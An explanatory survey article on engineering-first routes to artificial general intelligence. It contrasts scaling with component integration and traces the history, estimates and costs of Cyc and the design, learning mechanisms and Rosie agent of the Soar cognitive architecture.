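# Engineering-first approaches to artificial general intelligence and their timelines

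## What it means to treat general intelligence as an engineering problem

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can learn and do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks a person can. Researchers disagree about the exact test for it, and even more about how to build it. The best-known route is scaling, which means improving one kind of trained model by giving it more computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers, also called weights, that training sets). The model is usually a language model, a neural network that learns to predict text and then, in most cases, is trained further to follow instructions and reason.

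The engineering-first approach starts from a list of abilities that a mind seems to need, typically memory, reasoning, planning, perception and learning. Researchers build a component for each ability, with its own function and a defined interface to the other components, and then try to connect the components well. Some programmes use a cognitive architecture, which is a complete design of memories, processes and control that is fixed in advance and expected to support all of an agent's thinking. The oldest programme covered here, Cyc, began in 1984, and the newest are the systems that companies were building around language models in 2026.

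### A correction from last week

Suppose an accountant uses an AI assistant to plan work for her clients. Last Tuesday she corrected it, saying that one client, a school, closes its books in June, not December. Today she asks for a schedule of the school's filings.

A language model on its own will probably get this wrong. Its weights stopped changing when training ended, so Tuesday's conversation had no effect on them. The correction was only in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at once, and was lost when the session closed. A larger model may contain more information about school accounts in general, but this school's accounts were not in the training data. Defenders of scaling can reply that developers could build a window long enough to hold every past conversation, or retrain the model often enough to include Tuesday's. Neither idea is absurd, though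 both would be expensive.

The engineering answer is to add a memory. The harness is the software around a language model that manages its memory, tools and sequence of steps. In this case, it has to detect that the accountant's remark was a correction, write a note, file it where a search will find it, fetch it when today's request arrives, and put it in the context window next to the request. Every step can fail. If the note reads "books close in June" without naming the school, the assistant may shift the deadlines for all her clients. *Agentic Systems*, a university text from Santa Barbara, describes the general problem that each memory entry takes up space in a limited context window and may reinforce a mistake.

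By contrast, continual learning means learning from new experience during use while keeping earlier learning intact. In an assistant with this ability, the correction would change what the system had learned about the client, so it would not look up a note about the school. Its audit dates and cash forecasts would also change, although nobody had filed a note about either. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned earlier when engineers train it on new material.

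The size of the remaining gap differs between the two abilities. MLSysBook's *AGI Systems*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine learning systems, gives the outdated example of ChatGPT failing to recall a detail from yesterday's conversation. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* (2026), Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped organise AGI as a field in the 2000s, pointed out to the podcast host Liron Shapira that Claude can carry information between sessions and that OpenAI's products can too, though less reliably. The companies narrowed the gap by adding a component, which counts in favour of the engineering-first approach. But the models' weights stay frozen, and Goertzel regards external memory stores as a commercial workaround that does not make sense for building AGI.

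### Two claims in one thesis

Vinci Rufus, a web developer with more than 25 years' experience, stated the thesis in the title of an August 2025 essay, *AGI is an engineering problem, not a model training problem*. A published summary of the essay, *AGI Requires Systems Engineering, Not Just Model Scaling*, quotes his two claims, that scaling now brings diminishing returns and that AGI will come from "engineered systems that combine models, memory, context, and deterministic workflows". Deterministic workflows are fixed sequences of steps that ordinary software carries out the same way each time. Rufus says he is building an "enterprise-grade Agentic Platform", so he has a commercial interest in the second claim.

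*Why AGI Is a Systems Problem, Not a Model*, a set of course notes by Panboonyuen (2026), makes the same two claims, that scaling alone "will never be sufficient" and that AGI is a system of interacting components. "Never" makes the first claim much stronger than "diminishing returns", since returns can diminish and scaling can still reach general intelligence. Diminishing returns are also hard to establish, because the companies that train the largest models also engineer heavily around them. Goertzel's example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. An accidental leak of its source code exposed some 600,000 lines of software surrounding the language model, full of what he calls "neural-symbolic hackery", a mixture of neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. When such a product improves, an outsider cannot easily tell how much of the gain came from the model and how much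 from the surrounding software.

Even if the claim about scaling is right, the claim about integration does not follow from it, and several people accept the first without the second.

Torrielli, in *AGI Is Not Coming*, compares present systems to something that has memorized a library perfectly but cannot write a new book. He allows that "engineering modules around a static core" may be a necessary research step, but denies that it is the path to AGI. On this view, even the best filing system would not change the model that reads the files for the accountant's assistant. Rafailov, a researcher at the AI company Thinking Machines, also doubts that continued scaling will reach AGI, but he blames training. As VentureBeat's *Thinking Machines challenges OpenAI's AI scaling strategy* reports, he thinks current methods reward a model for finishing the task in front of it and treat anything more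 general as wasted computation. If he is right, the first remedy to try is a different training objective, and the result might well still be a single model. *Sutskever Refuses to Answer the Q* recounts that when an interviewer asked Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, how machines could come to learn as people do, he replied that he had many opinions but that researchers no longer discuss all such ideas freely.

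*Beyond big models*, Brodsky's article for IBM, reports a survey in which AI experts grew more sceptical of scaling. The survey supports only half of the thesis, because an expert who doubts scaling might favour integration, a new learning algorithm, or no particular alternative.

The textbook chapter argues more fully for integration. Its central thesis is that AGI is "primarily a systems integration challenge rather than an algorithmic breakthrough". Much of the argument rests on compound AI systems, in which several specialised components work together under a coordinator. The chapter's example is ChatGPT, which can analyse stock market trends by fetching current prices through web search, running the statistics in a code interpreter and explaining the findings with the language model. Engineers can replace one module without retraining the others, and when an answer is wrong they can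 check whether retrieval, reasoning or generation failed.

These are good reasons to build products this way, but it is less clear whether they are reasons to expect AGI. The chapter's two analogies help less than they seem to. One is a company in which a chief executive delegates work to departments. But people staff those departments, and people already have general intelligence, so the analogy already includes what the components are supposed to produce. The other is the brain, which has separate regions for vision, memory, planning and movement. The brain does suggest that a mind may need many specialised parts, but its parts evolved together and learn together rather than being designed separately and then joined.

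AlphaGeometry (Trinh et al., 2024) is better evidence. A neural network guides the search for a proof, and a symbolic engine, which applies logical rules exactly, checks the result. It solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from recent International Mathematical Olympiads. Geometry suits this arrangement because a proof is either valid or not. No engine can check in the same way whether the accountant meant her remark to cover one client or all of them.

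Connecting such parts is also harder than it looks in a diagram. The chapter divides the work of joining neural and symbolic components into three problems. The first is representation. A neural network works on long lists of numbers and a logic engine works on discrete symbols, so something has to translate between them without losing what matters. The second is scheduling, since the two kinds of computation run best on different hardware. The third is learning. Engineers train a neural network by measuring how a small change in each weight would alter the error, but a logical step either applies or does not, so it provides no such gradual signal. A mistake that appears after the logic engine has run is therefore hard to trace to the weights that caused it.

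### Existing parts and missing parts

Supporters of integration disagree about what is still missing. Goertzel told Shapira that language models need to be combined with several other ideas, and that "the needed ideas are already there in the historical AI field". In his view, the remaining work is to put them together properly. He also rejects the strong form of the bitter lesson, the argument that general methods with more computation beat hand-built designs.

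Later in the same conversation he makes a large exception. He says that reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) still suffers from catastrophic forgetting at today's scale, and that "you need some algorithmic innovation" to get past it. He might answer that his own team and others have prototyped all the missing abilities for years, but a working prototype doesn't show that an idea will work at full size, connected to everything else. Continual learning is also the ability he thinks frozen models lack. His position is perhaps best described as requiring both the integration of existing ideas and at least one new invention.

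The textbook chapter contains a similar tension. It calls for "new theoretical frameworks and engineering methodologies", then says in the next paragraph that AGI does not require an algorithmic breakthrough.

Others emphasize what nobody has invented yet. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, replying to Sam Altman's claim that OpenAI was confident it could build AGI, listed weaknesses that he called known problems with no "principled" solution so far. One is distribution shift, the drop in performance when a case differs from those in the training data, which Marcus traces to his own work of 1998. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* includes data efficiency, the ability to learn from a handful of examples. It gives the example of AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, which had to imitate 971,000 human games before it could learn by trial and error.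 At ten minutes a game, that is about 18.5 years of continuous play.

Lists of missing parts go out of date, and chatbot memory is not the only example. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* suggests that examples in the context window may only help a model recall ideas from its training. Its evidence is that models struggled with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that each depend on an unfamiliar rule. Later models have done much better on the first version of that test, so this evidence is now much weaker, though the question about recall may still be a good one.

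The disagreement matters a great deal for dates. If every part exists, the remaining work is a list of tasks, and a programme can estimate it roughly as a builder would, from staff, money and experience of similar jobs, though the estimate may be badly wrong. If a part is missing, the system cannot be complete until the last invention arrives and is connected to the rest, and extra staff will not reliably bring an invention forward. The chance of meeting a given date falls quickly as the number of missing parts grows. If a plan needs three inventions, each with an independent 70 percent chance of arriving by 2030, the chance of having them all by then is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, and they would still have to be connected. The chance may be higher if the inventions are related, since one discovery could fill two gaps.

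Scaling gives forecasters a quantity to extrapolate, though an uncertain one. MLSysBook has two estimates of the computation AGI would need, 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations from scaling laws and 6.3 × 10²³ from comparisons with biology, which differ by a factor of about 400. Integration has no comparable curve to extrapolate. Goertzel expects human-level AGI around 2029, perhaps 2027 or 2032, but he takes the year from Ray Kurzweil's 2005 extrapolation of computer hardware, not from an estimate of the work his own design still needs. He says the date would hold whether scaling or integration got there first.

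### Where the language model sits

Engineering-first plans also differ in how they use a language model. Some don't use one, others use it as one component among several, and in the rest it is the core, around which engineers build memory, tools and checks.

The core of a system controls when its components are used. Goertzel wants the language model to be a component, a "knowledge oracle" that plugs into a primary cognitive loop and runs only when the loop calls it. In the accountant's case, such a system would store the correction in its own memory and reason about the school's deadlines there. It might use the language model only to interpret her request or word the reply. With a language model as the core, the model's output determines what happens next, including whether the system looks up Tuesday's note.

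| Programme | Role of a language model | What sits at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc | None | Facts and rules that people wrote by hand, with software that draws inferences from them |
| Soar | None in the basic design | A fixed cycle for choosing and carrying out the next step, drawing on several memories |
| OpenCog and Hyperon | One component | A shared memory on which many methods of learning and reasoning operate |
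| Aigo | None at the core | A store of knowledge meant to update during use |
| LeCun's modular agent | None at the core | A world model, which predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the agent's own actions |
| Systems built around language models | The core | The language model, with a harness supplying memory, tools and the sequence of steps |

These roles can change. For instance, researchers have connected language models to Soar as an outside source of knowledge. In those experiments, the model is a component, and Soar's own cycle still controls the system.

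## Cyc: writing down common sense by hand

Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research company in Austin, Texas. He wanted a computer to have the knowledge that encyclopedia writers assume every reader already has, such as that nobody can be in two places at once. His staff would write this knowledge out one statement at a time, in a form a machine could reason with. He expected that once the machine had enough of it, it would learn the rest by reading, and later by doing its own research. He later founded the company Cycorp to continue the work.

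### Why knowledge had to come first

One of Lenat's reasons for this order came from expert systems, programs that advised on a narrow subject by applying rules taken from specialists. They often did well until a case fell outside the subject. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of such systems, illustrated this weakness with an imagined skin-disease program that diagnoses measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body. A doctor would know that cars don't catch diseases, but the program has no such general knowledge to fall back on.

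Lenat's own work on machine learning gave him another reason. His program AM started with 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for exploring them, and it surprised him hundreds of times. Its successor, Eurisko, ran for several thousand hours of computer time in half a dozen fields. Both eventually stalled. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought the learning methods were probably adequate and blamed the small stock of starting knowledge, because a learner takes in new things by relating them to what it already knows.

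Reading poses the same difficulty. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". Here "they" means the police, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. The grammar is identical, so a reader has to know something about police and demonstrators to tell who is meant. A machine would therefore need common sense to read, but would need to read to acquire common sense. Lenat proposed to "prime the pump" by having people write the first million or so statements by hand, after which the machine would learn mainly by reading.

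Much of this depends on why AM and Eurisko stalled. A learning program that stalls may lack knowledge or have a poor method of learning, and the stall alone doesn't show which. Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed a hypothesis called "Knowledge is All There Is", which held that intelligence requires no sophisticated control method that researchers had yet to discover. They claimed overwhelming evidence that knowledge matters, but only suggestive evidence that anyone could complete the programme before the end of the century.

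### How Cyc reaches a conclusion

Cycorp's ontologists, the staff who wrote the knowledge, searched texts for things the author had left the reader to fill in. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe a sentence in which someone leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know that the head is the horse's, and that if the word were "roof" instead, it would be the barn's. An ontologist would record that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then widen each statement as far as it stayed generally true, for example from "horses have heads" to "animals have heads".

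Widening leaves the ontologists far fewer statements to write. One rule in Cyc treats any two groups in the biological classification as separate unless one contains the other. Without it, the ontologists would have needed about 100 million statements like "no moose is a mouse" to cover just the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing.

At first the team stored knowledge in frames, which are records with slots to fill in. Frames made it awkward to express that Austin lies between Dallas and San Antonio, or that one country believes another wanted something. By the late 1980s the team had moved to CycL, a logical language whose entries are called assertions. CycL can express both kinds of fact, as well as statements about other statements.

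Lenat and Marcus work through a small case. A parent sees her daughter take her first step. Is the parent smiling? Six assertions bear on the question:

- People love their children.
- A person's daughter is one of that person's children.
- Anyone who sees an event knows who is acting and what they are doing.
- A first step is a significant accomplishment.
- It makes people happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
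- People smile when something makes them happy.

In logic, the first of these is ∀x ∀y ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y)), which means that if a person x has a child y, then x loves y.

The girl is the parent's daughter and therefore her child, so the parent loves her. The parent sees the walking, so she knows who is walking. According to the description of the situation, the girl has never walked before, so this is a first step and a significant accomplishment. Someone the parent loves has accomplished something significant, which makes the parent happy, so she smiles. None of the six assertions mentions both daughters and smiling.

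The software proves indirectly that the parent is smiling. It adds the statement that the parent is *not* smiling, then combines statements two at a time until it derives a contradiction. Since it treats all the other statements as true, it rejects the added one. It keeps every step, so it can answer "why?" with the whole chain of reasoning.

Rules such as "people love their children" have exceptions, so reasoning from them produces a strong argument, not a proof. Cyc's arguments often run to a hundred steps. If each step were 99 percent reliable and the errors were independent, the whole argument would hold only about 37 percent of the time. Lenat's team tried attaching numerical certainties to assertions, but this became unmanageable with dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Instead, Cyc gathers arguments for and against each answer and generally prefers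 the more specific arguments. For example, most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, but if most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque, Cyc will conclude that Fred from Vitoria probably speaks Basque.

The example also starts from a situation that somebody has already translated into logic. Cyc is much weaker at translating ordinary English into logic, and the plan for learning by reading depended on that ability.

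### Contexts and specialised reasoners

Many assertions are true only in certain circumstances. People can usually see each other's noses, but not in total darkness. Cyc therefore places its assertions in contexts, which the team calls microtheories, each with its own assumptions. In the *Star Wars* context Cyc can name several Jedi, but in the real-world context it answers that there are none. Contexts also keep assertions short, since assertions in the context for 2023 don't have to begin with "In the year 2023". To use an assertion from another context, Cyc has to bring along any assumptions that the two contexts don't share. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts.

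Making Cyc reason quickly was harder. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, the software developer Wolfram (2023) thinks Lenat at first saw the search for correct inferences as the main problem. A general theorem prover, a program that can in principle work through any set of logical statements, is extremely slow with a language as expressive as CycL. Most builders of symbolic systems choose a simpler language. Lenat kept CycL and added specialised reasoners, each with its own way of storing the knowledge it needs. To determine whether Austin is in the Milky Way, the theorem prover would have to follow dozens of links from city to state to country and outward. One specialised reasoner stores all such connections in advance and looks up the answer in a single step.

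Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 in 2023. At each stage of a problem, the fastest one that can make progress does so, and then all of them process what remains. Reasoners estimate how long they will take, and Cyc interrupts any that overrun. Lenat admitted in a footnote that the general theorem prover, the last resort, had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. His team switched it off around 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

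This clever engineering shows that components with a common interface can make an otherwise hopeless search practical, but it also added to the work done by hand. When Cyc was too slow for a new application, the team showed its reasoning to human specialists, asked how they avoided so many steps, and often used the answers to write another reasoner. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected that a standard program could apply whatever strategies the knowledge base contained.

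### The estimates and the bill

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, based their first estimate on a one-volume encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long. If each person entered a paragraph a day, the work would take about 150 person-years, and they allowed roughly a decade for it. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that fewer than a million frames would be needed, taking 200 person-years and $50 million, also over about a decade. They supported the frame count in several ways. For example, they multiplied 30,000 articles by 30 frames each to get 900,000, and they multiplied Marvin Minsky's figure of four new long-term memories an hour by the 200,000 hours they counted from birth to age 21 to get 800,000.

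Lenat published most of the later figures himself. The total cost comes from Liu's essay *Cyc*, written as an obituary for the project.

| Source | Knowledge | Effort | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenat and colleagues, 1985 estimate | An encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles | About 150 person-years of data entry | Not given | Roughly a decade |
| Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987 estimate | Under a million frames | About 200 person-years | $50 million | About a decade |
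| Lenat, reached by 1995 | About a million assertions, using 100,000 concepts | About 100 person-years | Not given | 11 years |
| Lenat and Marcus, reached by 2023 | Tens of millions of assertions | 2,000 person-years | Not given | Four decades |
| Liu, final reckoning | 30 million rules | 2,000 person-years | $200 million | 40 years |

Cyc took ten times as much effort as estimated in 1987 and four times as much money, before adjusting for inflation. The first stage was supposed to last ten years but was still going after almost forty. Cyc ended up with 30 million assertions, while the plan called for fewer than a million frames. The two counts aren't directly comparable because one frame can hold several assertions.

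In 1995, however, the project looked roughly on course. Lenat described the original plan as a million hand-written assertions, and his staff had written about that many in half the person-years that he and Feigenbaum had allowed. He said that Cyc was close to being able to support reading and machine learning, and that his hopes for both over the next ten years were "very high". So slow data entry can't explain what happened afterwards. Either a million assertions was far too few, or quantity was never the main obstacle.

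### The reading stage

*Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes Liu's verdict that Lenat repeatedly predicted an imminent breakthrough and that "it never came". The rate at which staff added assertions fits that verdict. Up to 1995 they wrote about 10,000 per person-year. If Liu's total is right, they wrote another 29 million over the next 1,900 person-years, or about 15,000 per person-year. This comparison is rough, because the team may have changed how it counted and also spent time on software. But Lenat and Feigenbaum had drawn a graph in which hand-coding was a nearly flat line and learning by reading rose past it, and more than three decades later Cyc was still close to the flat line.

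Lenat and Marcus mention that language software sped up data entry, as did turning parts of the work into a game, but people still checked each assertion by hand before it went in. In 1985 Lenat and colleagues had suggested hiring more people if the work fell behind. Cycorp later tried larger teams and generally found that total output fell, because the work lost coherence and chains of reporting grew longer.

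Cyc may simply have been short of the threshold, and the 1985 plan included a way to find out. Each new encyclopedia article then required dozens of new common-sense frames, and Lenat and colleagues guessed that after a few thousand articles the number would settle at about one new frame for every ten articles. A fall of that size would have been good evidence that the store of common sense was filling up. Lenat and Marcus don't report what happened to the rate. Without such a measure, a supporter can respond to any disappointing result by calling for more knowledge, and nobody can tell whether that is sensible.

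Language models have since learned to use text without a hand-written foundation, which is strong evidence against Lenat's view that the foundation had to come first. Lenat and Marcus concede that ChatGPT and its rivals converse better than Cyc, and about almost anything. This is also what we would expect from the bitter lesson.

### What people used it for

By 1995 Lenat had a working prototype that checked databases against common sense. It could flag an employee whose hiring date came before his birth, or one listed as her own emergency contact. *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) describes Goldman Sachs as a user. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Lucid, a new company selling the technology, was helping the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type "Find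 patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation), and the system was meant to return suitable patients and explain why it chose them.

The clinic's system required new medical knowledge and a new interface, as is normal for business software. Lenat had hoped that a broad store of common sense would make each new subject easier to add, but a few commercial projects aren't enough to show how much easier it became.

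A research project with the same clinic suited Cyc better. Researchers had statistical links between patients' genetic mutations and their diseases, but many of the links were spurious. For each link, Cyc searched for a causal chain that could explain it. For example, a chain might run from a mutation near a gene, through the protein that the gene produces, to a disturbance in bone and early osteoporosis. These chains often predicted another effect along the way, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers could look for in the patients' records. The project is evidence for combining statistics with logic, but it doesn't show that Cyc could learn alone, because the guesses it tested came from statistics.

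None of these cases tests general intelligence. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc ever had general intelligence, and also blames Cycorp's secrecy and insularity, which made the project's claims harder for outsiders to assess.

### The defence, and Cyc after Lenat

Lenat's defenders can fairly say that critics judge Cyc by the wrong goal. In a talk, *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, Lenat described his aim as "mental amplification", making people better at thinking as engines made them stronger. By that standard, a tool that helps doctors is a success. He also never promised that the larger plan would work, and wrote in 1995 that he and Mary Shepherd had started "knowing we had little chance of success".

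Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) makes the case for Cyc by criticizing machine learning, which it says finds correlation without causation, requires large amounts of data and can't explain its results. In 2023, Lenat and Marcus listed 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, including explaining its reasoning and revising its beliefs, and argued that language models struggled with most of them. Some of their examples are dated. The ChatGPT of that time told them that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, then that there was no way to know whether he dies in it. Their point about unwritten knowledge holds up better. Hardly anyone writes that people believe cats can breathe, because everybody knows it. A language model might still learn this from the many sentences that take it for granted.

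Lenat and Marcus proposed combining Cyc with language models. Cyc could catch a model's false statements, supply millions of common-sense sentences for training, infer consequences the model had missed, and give explanations that people could check. The model could translate English into CycL, the step that had held Cyc back. When Cycorp's staff asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date, the result briefly amazed them. Then they noticed that the translation had the date touching the object. Lenat and Marcus thought such drafts might still be close enough for Cyc to repair. These were mostly proposals, and the finished project they cite, the genetic one, paired Cyc with statistics, not a language model.

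Lenat died on 31 August 2023 (Erdem, 2023, *Douglas B. Lenat*), a month after the date on his paper with Marcus. The last listed stable release of Cyc is from November 2017. The idea of using exact logic to check a neural network's guesses has fared better, as AlphaGeometry shows, but nobody has shown that tens of millions of hand-written assertions can be used to check guesses about everyday life the way the rules of geometry are used in AlphaGeometry.

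## Soar: one fixed design for all thinking

Lenat's team worked mostly on what a machine should know. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, was more interested in the machinery that applies knowledge, and he argued that a mind uses the same machinery for everything it does. In the early 1980s, Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom built Soar, a cognitive architecture based on this idea. Laird was still extending it forty years later.

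### Newell's case for a single architecture

The argument began as a complaint about psychology. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, a commentary on a symposium in the early 1970s, Newell admired the experiments but wrote that half of him was "half distressed and half confused". Psychologists kept discovering phenomena and explaining each one by asking an either-or question, such as whether people search memory one item at a time or all at once. Newell doubted the answers would ever add up to an account of a whole mind.

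Mind Hacks' *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015) describes remedies Newell proposed. One was to analyse a single complex task completely, which would expose contradictions between theories of its different aspects. Another was to write one program for many tasks. If the same program must do subtraction, follow a sentence and plan a route, its builders can't invent a new kind of memory for each experiment, and a change that improves its subtraction may make its planning worse. Newell worked on Soar, his attempt at such a program, until he died in 1992.

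A single design also appeals to people who want to build a mind, because what an agent learns in one task is in a form it can use in others. In *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture*, Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (1991) explicitly assessed Soar as a basis for general intelligence.

Psychologists had reservations about Soar. *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* argues that Newell had no adequate answer to the difficulties that faced the grand theories of the 1930s, or to the problem of irrelevant specification. This second problem arises because programmers have to settle many details just to make a program run, so it is hard to tell which ones are claims about the mind. The problem matters less for AGI, because an artificial mind need not match a human one, but it leaves open why the fixed design should have these parts and not others.

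### One turn of the decision cycle

According to the Soar manual, the architecture cannot solve any problem until someone adds knowledge to it. This knowledge is stored in procedural memory as if-then rules. A separate working memory holds the current situation as small facts, such as "B is a block" and "B is on the table". The agent acts by choosing operators, which can be physical actions, such as moving a block, or mental ones, such as adding two numbers.

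Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, divides the cycle into five phases:

1. **Input.** Soar puts new data from the senses, and anything it has fetched from other memories, into working memory.
2. **Elaboration.** Every rule whose conditions match the situation fires, many of them at once. Some rules draw conclusions, for example that a block with nothing on top of it is clear. Others propose operators, and others compare the proposals by adding preferences, such as "this one is better than that one" or "reject this one". If the situation changes so that a rule no longer matches, Soar withdraws whatever the rule added.
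3. **Selection.** When no more rules fire, a fixed procedure uses the preferences to pick one operator.
4. **Application.** Rules for the chosen operator change working memory or prepare a command for the motors. These changes stay in place after the rules stop matching.
5. **Output.** Soar sends out the commands and returns to the input phase.

Laird says that real-time behaviour needs a cycle time of about 50 milliseconds, and that Soar achieves this even with millions of items in its long-term memories.

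Many earlier rule systems picked one rule at each step and carried it out. Soar instead picks an operator, such as moving a block, and each rule only contributes to that choice. A programmer can therefore add a rule that rejects moving any block already in the tower without rewriting the rule that proposes moves.

### An impasse and the rule it leaves behind

The manual's running example has three blocks, A, B and C, on a table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The manual's program chooses at random when several moves are possible. Suppose instead that the agent has rules for proposing and carrying out moves, but none for choosing between them.

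On the first attempt, the agent proposes six moves, since each block could go on top of either of the others. No rule has added a preference, so the selection procedure can't pick one, and Soar has reached an impasse. (An impasse also arises when no rule proposes an operator, or when the agent has chosen an operator but lacks the knowledge to carry it out.)

Soar responds by creating a substate, also called a subgoal, which is a separate workspace for settling the choice. The substate is linked to the original problem and runs the same decision cycle. If the agent has rules for looking ahead, it can try each move on an imagined copy of the blocks and keep going until the tower is finished. Moving B onto C first takes two moves in total, moving B onto A first takes three, and each of the other four first moves leads to a total of four. The substate therefore produces a preference for moving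 B onto C. Soar can now make the original choice, so it deletes the substate and moves the block.

Chunking happens when the substate produces its result. Soar traces back through the rules that led to the preference to find which facts about the original situation they relied on. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule and the preference becomes its action, so the rule doesn't include the imagined moves. In this case, the new rule would be roughly that if three clear blocks are on the table, and the goal is to have the first on the second and the second on the third, Soar should prefer moving the second onto the third.

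With B on C, the agent could put A on B, put B on A, or return B to the table. It reaches another impasse, looks ahead again and stores another rule.

On the second attempt, the agent again proposes six moves. The first new rule matches during the elaboration phase and adds its preference, so Soar selects B onto C immediately. Soar then uses the other new rule to select A onto B. The agent builds the tower in two decisions with no impasse. If the look-ahead never relied on the blocks' names, the rules will work for any three blocks arranged in the same way. According to a Soar tutorial, plans learned for one problem may also transfer to part of another.

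*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), which draws on Soar to describe agents built around language models, compares this rule learning to a program updating its own source code. It is also a form of continual learning, because the agent keeps its old rules when it adds a new one.

But chunking can only store what the agent worked out in the substate. In another Soar tutorial, three simple rules move a game character to a neighbouring cell that contains food. When no neighbouring cell has any, the character stops moving, and Soar keeps creating new states without making progress. An impasse shows exactly where the agent's knowledge runs out, but it doesn't supply the missing knowledge.

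### Memories and learning added later

Laird gives an example that uses several of the later components together. An agent built by his colleague James Boggs is asked to imagine the word "WOW", turn it upside down, and say when it last saw the sister of the person the new word names. The spatial-visual system, a component for working with images and shapes, rotates the word and recognizes "MOM". Semantic memory supplies the mother's sister, and episodic memory supplies the last time the agent saw her.

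**Semantic memory** holds facts about the world. Early versions of Soar had no separate store for them, and keeping them all in working memory would have been slow, because matching rules takes significantly longer as working memory grows. To retrieve a fact, a rule supplies a partial description, such as a room with a trash can in it, and Soar fetches the best match. It favours facts that were used recently or are linked to the current situation. If the agent is dealing with a canoe trip, for example, "bank" is more likely to bring up the side of a river than a financial institution. Agents can load facts from existing databases or store their own, but Soar still doesn't learn facts automatically.

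**Episodic memory** records what happened and when. Soar saves a snapshot of the current situation after every decision. A robot can search these snapshots for the last time it saw an object that is now out of view, then step backwards or forwards from there. To save space, Soar stores only the changes between snapshots, but old ones still become slower to retrieve as the collection grows.

**Reinforcement learning** helps with choices that the agent can't settle by reasoning, such as how fast a robot should approach an object. A rule gives an operator a number, its expected future reward, and Soar adjusts the number after the agent acts. In the standard form of the calculation,

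new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × next value − old value)

where α is the learning rate and γ is a discount on later rewards. If the old value is 2, the reward is 1, the next operator's value is 5, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the new value is 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 4.5 − 2) = 2.35. Soar uses these numbers only when its other preferences leave the choice open. A programmer can therefore forbid collisions from the start and let the robot learn the rest by trial and error.

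These components can help one another. For instance, chunking can turn the result of planning into a rule with a starting value, which reinforcement learning then improves. Laird lists eight such combinations of reasoning and learning. These are good evidence that the common design lets its parts work together, but they come mostly from separate projects, so they don't show one agent using all eight.

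### Rosie

Rosie, a Soar agent that Laird's group has developed since 2011, learns new tasks from instructions in English. To teach it a game, a person explains the goal, the legal moves, what counts as failing, and any special terms, such as "captured". Rosie can store a description of a task in semantic memory and work from it step by step. With practice, chunking turns those steps into rules, and Rosie performs the task faster.

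Rosie has learned more than 60 games and puzzles in this way, including tic-tac-toe, Sudoku and river-crossing puzzles. It has also learned to control mobile robots that fetch and deliver things. In simulation, it learned to patrol a building, clean up rooms and raise the alarm if there was a fire. In an article for The Conversation, Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, who works on the ACT-R architecture, report that Rosie can transfer what it learns from one game to another.

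Laird says that Rosie generalizes from a single teaching interaction. AlphaStar started from nearly a million human games, but it was learning to play one very complicated game well, while Rosie was learning what the game is from someone who already understood it.

The single lesson also depends on a lot of earlier work by Laird's group, which gave Rosie the knowledge it uses to understand instructions and learn tasks. Rosie still can't process unrestricted English, and Laird writes that without close human guidance it "is unable to get very far on its own". For example, it can't form new abstract concepts independently. A person also has to teach it each new task, though one lesson per task is very little teaching by the standards of machine learning.

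### The Common Model of Cognition and the brain

By one count, researchers had nearly 50 active cognitive architectures. Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom thought this raised awkward questions about whether the field had a coherent path to AGI. Between them they had helped develop Soar, ACT-R and Sigma, and they noticed that these architectures had converged on much the same structure despite different aims. Laird (2022) explains in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* that ACT-R is mainly meant to model human behaviour, while Soar is mainly meant to support general AI agents. In 2017 the three researchers published the shared structure as a "standard model of the mind", by analogy with the Standard Model of particle physics, and invited others to refine it. Researchers now call it the Common Model of Cognition.

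The model has five components: perception, action, working memory, procedural memory for skills, and long-term memory for facts and experiences. The other components interact through working memory, and all five run in parallel. The system learns as a side effect of whatever it is processing, so it doesn't have to decide what to learn.

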